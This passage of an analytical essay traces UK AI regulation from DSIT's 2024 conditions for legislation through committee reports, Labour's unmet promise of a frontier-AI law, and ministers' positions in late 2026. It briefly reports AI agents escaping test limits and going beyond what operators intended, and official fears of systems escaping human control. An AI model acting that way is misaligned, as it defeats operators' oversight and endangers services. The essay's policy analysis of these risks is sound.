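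DSIT did change its position on the most capable general-purpose models. It set out early thinking on binding requirements for the few companies that develop them, and accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities, as Computer Weekly reported. Privacy Laws & Business' *No AI law for now but recognition that it may be needed* describes this as the first time the government had recognised that such developers might need binding rules. Donelan had told the Committee in December that a law would come eventually, but not whom it would bind.

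The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had found a targeted way to reduce the risk. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the problem, and be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

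These conditions gave the Committee a clearer idea of what might change the government's mind, but they were demanding, and DSIT would judge whether they had been met. They were also hard to reconcile with what Donelan had said about speed. If a bill takes a year to pass and a new generation of models can arrive in six months, a government that waits until its safeguards are inadequate will spend at least a year without adequate ones. DSIT could have reduced that delay by preparing a bill in advance and introducing it only if the conditions were met.

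DSIT agreed to the Committee's other request, for a regulatory gap analysis, less than two months after Donelan had defended a more informal process. It also asked key regulators to publish plans by 30 April 2024 that set out the AI risks in their areas, the expertise they had and what they intended to do over the following year. In the Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, Clark welcomed the further details of the government's approach.

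## The final report, a new government and the promised law, May 2024 to December 2026

The Committee agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, with a general election approaching, and Parliament published it five days later as HC 38. The MPs had wanted a bill before the election, but there was no longer time for one. They addressed their recommendations to the next government.

The Committee also asked for less than before, saying the next government should "stand ready" to introduce an AI law if existing law, the regulators' work and the leading developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It mentioned the due regard duty that DSIT had once planned, but no longer included it in its recommendations on legislation. It had also stopped worrying that the EU's rules would become the default. It now saw no international standard emerging, found faults in both the EU and US approaches,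 and thought the UK was entitled to its own.

The Committee did want more openness about when ministers would act. It asked the government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to give Parliament a quarterly review of whether AI had met those criteria. DSIT had published its own conditions in February, but nothing obliged it to report on them, whereas under the Committee's plan ministers would have had to explain any decision to wait.

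The MPs offered provisional answers to their twelve challenges. They accepted that the workings of some models would remain unexplainable and wanted people to test the outputs instead, which is close to what clinicians and researchers in Birmingham had told them in 2022. They wanted a licensing framework for copyright works used in training. They also thought the government and regulators should help settle who is liable for harm, rather than leave it all to the courts.

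### Regulators' powers, coordination and money

The competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators told the Committee they were well placed to deal with AI in their sectors, but Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, wanted the government to look for gaps between regulators. DSIT had agreed in February to a regulatory gap analysis. The Committee welcomed this but pointed out that the outgoing Parliament could no longer change any regulator's powers in response. It asked the next government to publish the results and to legislate quickly if they showed a need.

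The Ada Lovelace Institute had already carried out its own gap analysis in July 2023. Computer Weekly recalled its finding that "large swathes" of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. Nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, an uneven network of regulators covered education and policing, and no regulator directly oversaw some of the work of central government departments. Emran Mian of DSIT had told the Committee that he had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. The institute's finding does not contradict him, but it shows the limits of his answer, because some fields had no regulator with clear overall responsibility. One was recruitment, which DSIT had used as an example in the white paper.

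To improve coordination, DSIT planned a steering committee where government officials and key regulators would share knowledge. The MPs wanted this committee to give regulators guidance on overlapping remits and, where necessary, to direct them, while respecting their independence. It is hard to see how a committee that includes government officials could direct regulators and still respect their independence. The MPs also suggested joint investigations, a simpler way to refer cases, and more sharing of information, which were easier to carry out.

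The Committee was most critical of the funding for regulators. DSIT had announced £10 million to build up their AI expertise, and the Committee called this "clearly insufficient". DSIT had asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI. An equal split would give each of them about £714,000, enough for a small team for a year. The Committee put that share at roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

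The sum shows how small the grant was compared with the industry, but a company's turnover is a poor guide to what its regulators need to spend. Regulators also raise money in different ways. The Financial Conduct Authority is funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates, while the Information Commissioner's Office receives a government grant as well as fees. Dawes gave the Committee better evidence when she said that the Treasury had capped Ofcom's budget in cash terms for many years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. The MPs asked the next government to agree further funding with the regulators and to consider a levy on industry.

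### Access to unreleased models

The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test advanced models, had no legal right to see them. It relied on the agreement developers made at the Bletchley Park summit. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the Institute access to a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The Institute published results for five models in May, but all five were already on the market.

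The Committee could not establish whether the report was true, and ministers would not say which unreleased models the Institute would test. The MPs said that, if true, the report would undermine the Institute's mission. They asked the government to name the models the Institute had tested before release, and to say what the Institute had found and whether the developers had made any changes. They also asked it to name any developer that had refused access and to give the developer's reasons. The summit agreement was not binding, so publicity was the only sanction against a company that broke it.

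### Labour's reply, January 2025

Labour won the election and set out its plans in the King's Speech in July 2024. It promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (quoted in BusinessCloud), but did not name a bill.

UK Parliament published the new government's response to the Committee (HC 591) on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the final report. Ministers agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They promised to consult shortly on a "highly targeted" law that would bind "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems, as quoted in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. In its reply to a separate AI action plan, the government planned the consultation for spring 2025, according to Whittaker's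 *Governance of AI*.

Labour's promise of a law went further than the final report, which had only asked ministers to be ready to legislate. The law would also differ from the one the Committee had wanted in 2023, because it would bind a few companies and not the regulators. For other uses of AI, Labour kept the Conservatives' approach of relying on existing regulators.

| What the Committee asked for | What the government replied | Outcome |
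|---|---|---|
| Readiness to introduce an AI law | It agreed that a law was necessary and promised to consult | Accepted |
| Criteria for deciding when to legislate | The consultation would cover how to identify the most powerful models | Deferred |
| A published gap analysis | Existing regulators were best placed, and a new Regulatory Innovation Office would support them | Deflected |
| More money for regulators, perhaps from a levy | It would provide funding to improve their AI capabilities | Accepted in general terms |
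| Support for the AI Safety Institute | It would give the Institute a basis in law | Accepted |
| Details of the Institute's tests and of any refusals of access | Many details were commercially sensitive | Largely refused |
| Wider compulsory use of the public register of algorithms | Central departments and about 85 other bodies had to use it; for others it was recommended | Partly accepted |

Whittaker's theme-by-theme summary of the response mentions no promise of quarterly reviews. Without them, ministers had no fixed date on which to explain any delay.

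The answer on testing was the least satisfactory. Commercial confidentiality may justify withholding a test result, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of a company that refused a test. Wiggin reports that 14 months after the summit, the government was still working on access agreements with developers.

### The consultation and the bill fail to appear

Ministers did not publish the consultation in spring 2025 and appear never to have done so. On 8 January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled", according to Westminster Brief. The speaker had expected regulation in the parliamentary session then nearing its end, and said that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy rules without knowing what they would be. Ministers had argued in 2022 and 2023 that a law would burden business, but promising one and not producing it also created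 a burden.

Six days later Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, answered a written question about ethical safeguards (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He pointed to existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, and to the government's commitment to improve regulators' capabilities, much as a Conservative minister could have done in 2023.

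The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill. Lewis Silkin (2026) called substantive AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence", and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made the same point. The closest measure was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which included powers to set up the kind of sandboxes that DSIT's white paper had favoured, across the economy. Sandboxes may help firms test AI products, but they would not impose the promised requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

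The gap analysis seems to have gone the same way, since neither government appears to have published one.

### Parliament's demands in 2026

By September 2026 Andy Burnham was Prime Minister and responsibility for AI policy had moved again. Narayan, now attending cabinet as Minister for AI, worked in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had meanwhile reported on social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms. It called the online safety regime "already out of date" and found "major holes" in it, according to Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*. It wanted the law to treat platforms as publishers, so that Ofcom could fine those that failed to deal with significant harm. In November 2023, Mian had cited the Online Safety Act as an example of how the law was changing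 to meet new needs. The Committee's later findings suggest that updating the law one sector at a time was too slow.

The Committee returned to AI safety on 4 September 2026, when it wrote to Narayan asking for an update (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In July, several OpenAI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped the limits of a test. Three days after the letter, Narayan (2026) told the House in *Artificial intelligence update* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had all reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. He also said that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

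Two other committees then asked for new law. The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, which reported on 14 September. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused". The report said that many regulators dealt with some of the harms, but no single body coordinated them, and some people would be unable to obtain redress. The committee also thought that developers could too easily pass liability on to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. DSIT had put off the question of liability in 2023, and it remained a problem more than three years later. The committee wanted a new law and an oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

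The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the new department, concentrated on the most advanced models. It opened its inquiry in October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then heard from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

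The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI and listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models, the lack of a compulsory system for reporting incidents, and insufficient power to stop a dangerous release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but noted that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee it access to new models before release. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had raised the same concern in May 2024, based on a press report. The later committee's finding deserves more weight because it had testimony from the companies and the Institute.

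Its members recommended specific laws against known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. They also called for digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. This programme was far larger than the short bill Greg Clark had asked for in 2023, and harder to draft. It was also much more specific about what a law should do than the earlier calls for legislation, which Stephen Metcalfe had found too vague.

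### Government policy in December 2026

In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Narayan (2026) gave the fullest account of the government's policy in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" but saying that the government would not rely on law alone. The accompanying Cabinet Office announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was more specific about what a law might contain. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to have serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported. They would also explore how to protect essential services, such as hospitals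 and utilities, from AI systems that escape human control.

This was the closest the government had come to putting new AI duties into law, though it had promised only to examine them. Rules designed to protect hospitals and utilities might also not cover a developer testing a new model on its own premises. Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but they remained free to ignore him.

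On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he wanted to begin "a new conversation about AI". He was answering a question from Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, who published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

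Burnham proposed four principles: humans should keep control of AI at every level; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. He presented them as a starting point for talks during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and did not announce a bill to enforce them at home.

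On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out the main domestic option, a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). He feared that developers would withhold their newest models from Britain in response to such a law, and thought that no country could pass one alone. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

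In early December 2026 the UK still had no AI-specific statute of the kind Labour had promised in January 2025, and a senior minister had now argued against passing one. Existing regulators continued to apply existing laws, and developers still chose whether to let the government test their models before release.

Reynolds's fear is reasonable for a medium-sized market that depends on foreign developers. The EU's AI Act partly tests it by placing binding duties on the developers of the largest models, including duties to evaluate them and monitor serious incidents. But a company would lose much more by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain, so even good results there would not show that developers would accept similar duties in Britain. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. That is legally true, but Reynolds was worried that companies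 might not accept those terms. If he is right, the Institute's access is also less secure than it looks, because a developer that would leave the country to avoid a compulsory test could just as easily refuse a voluntary one.
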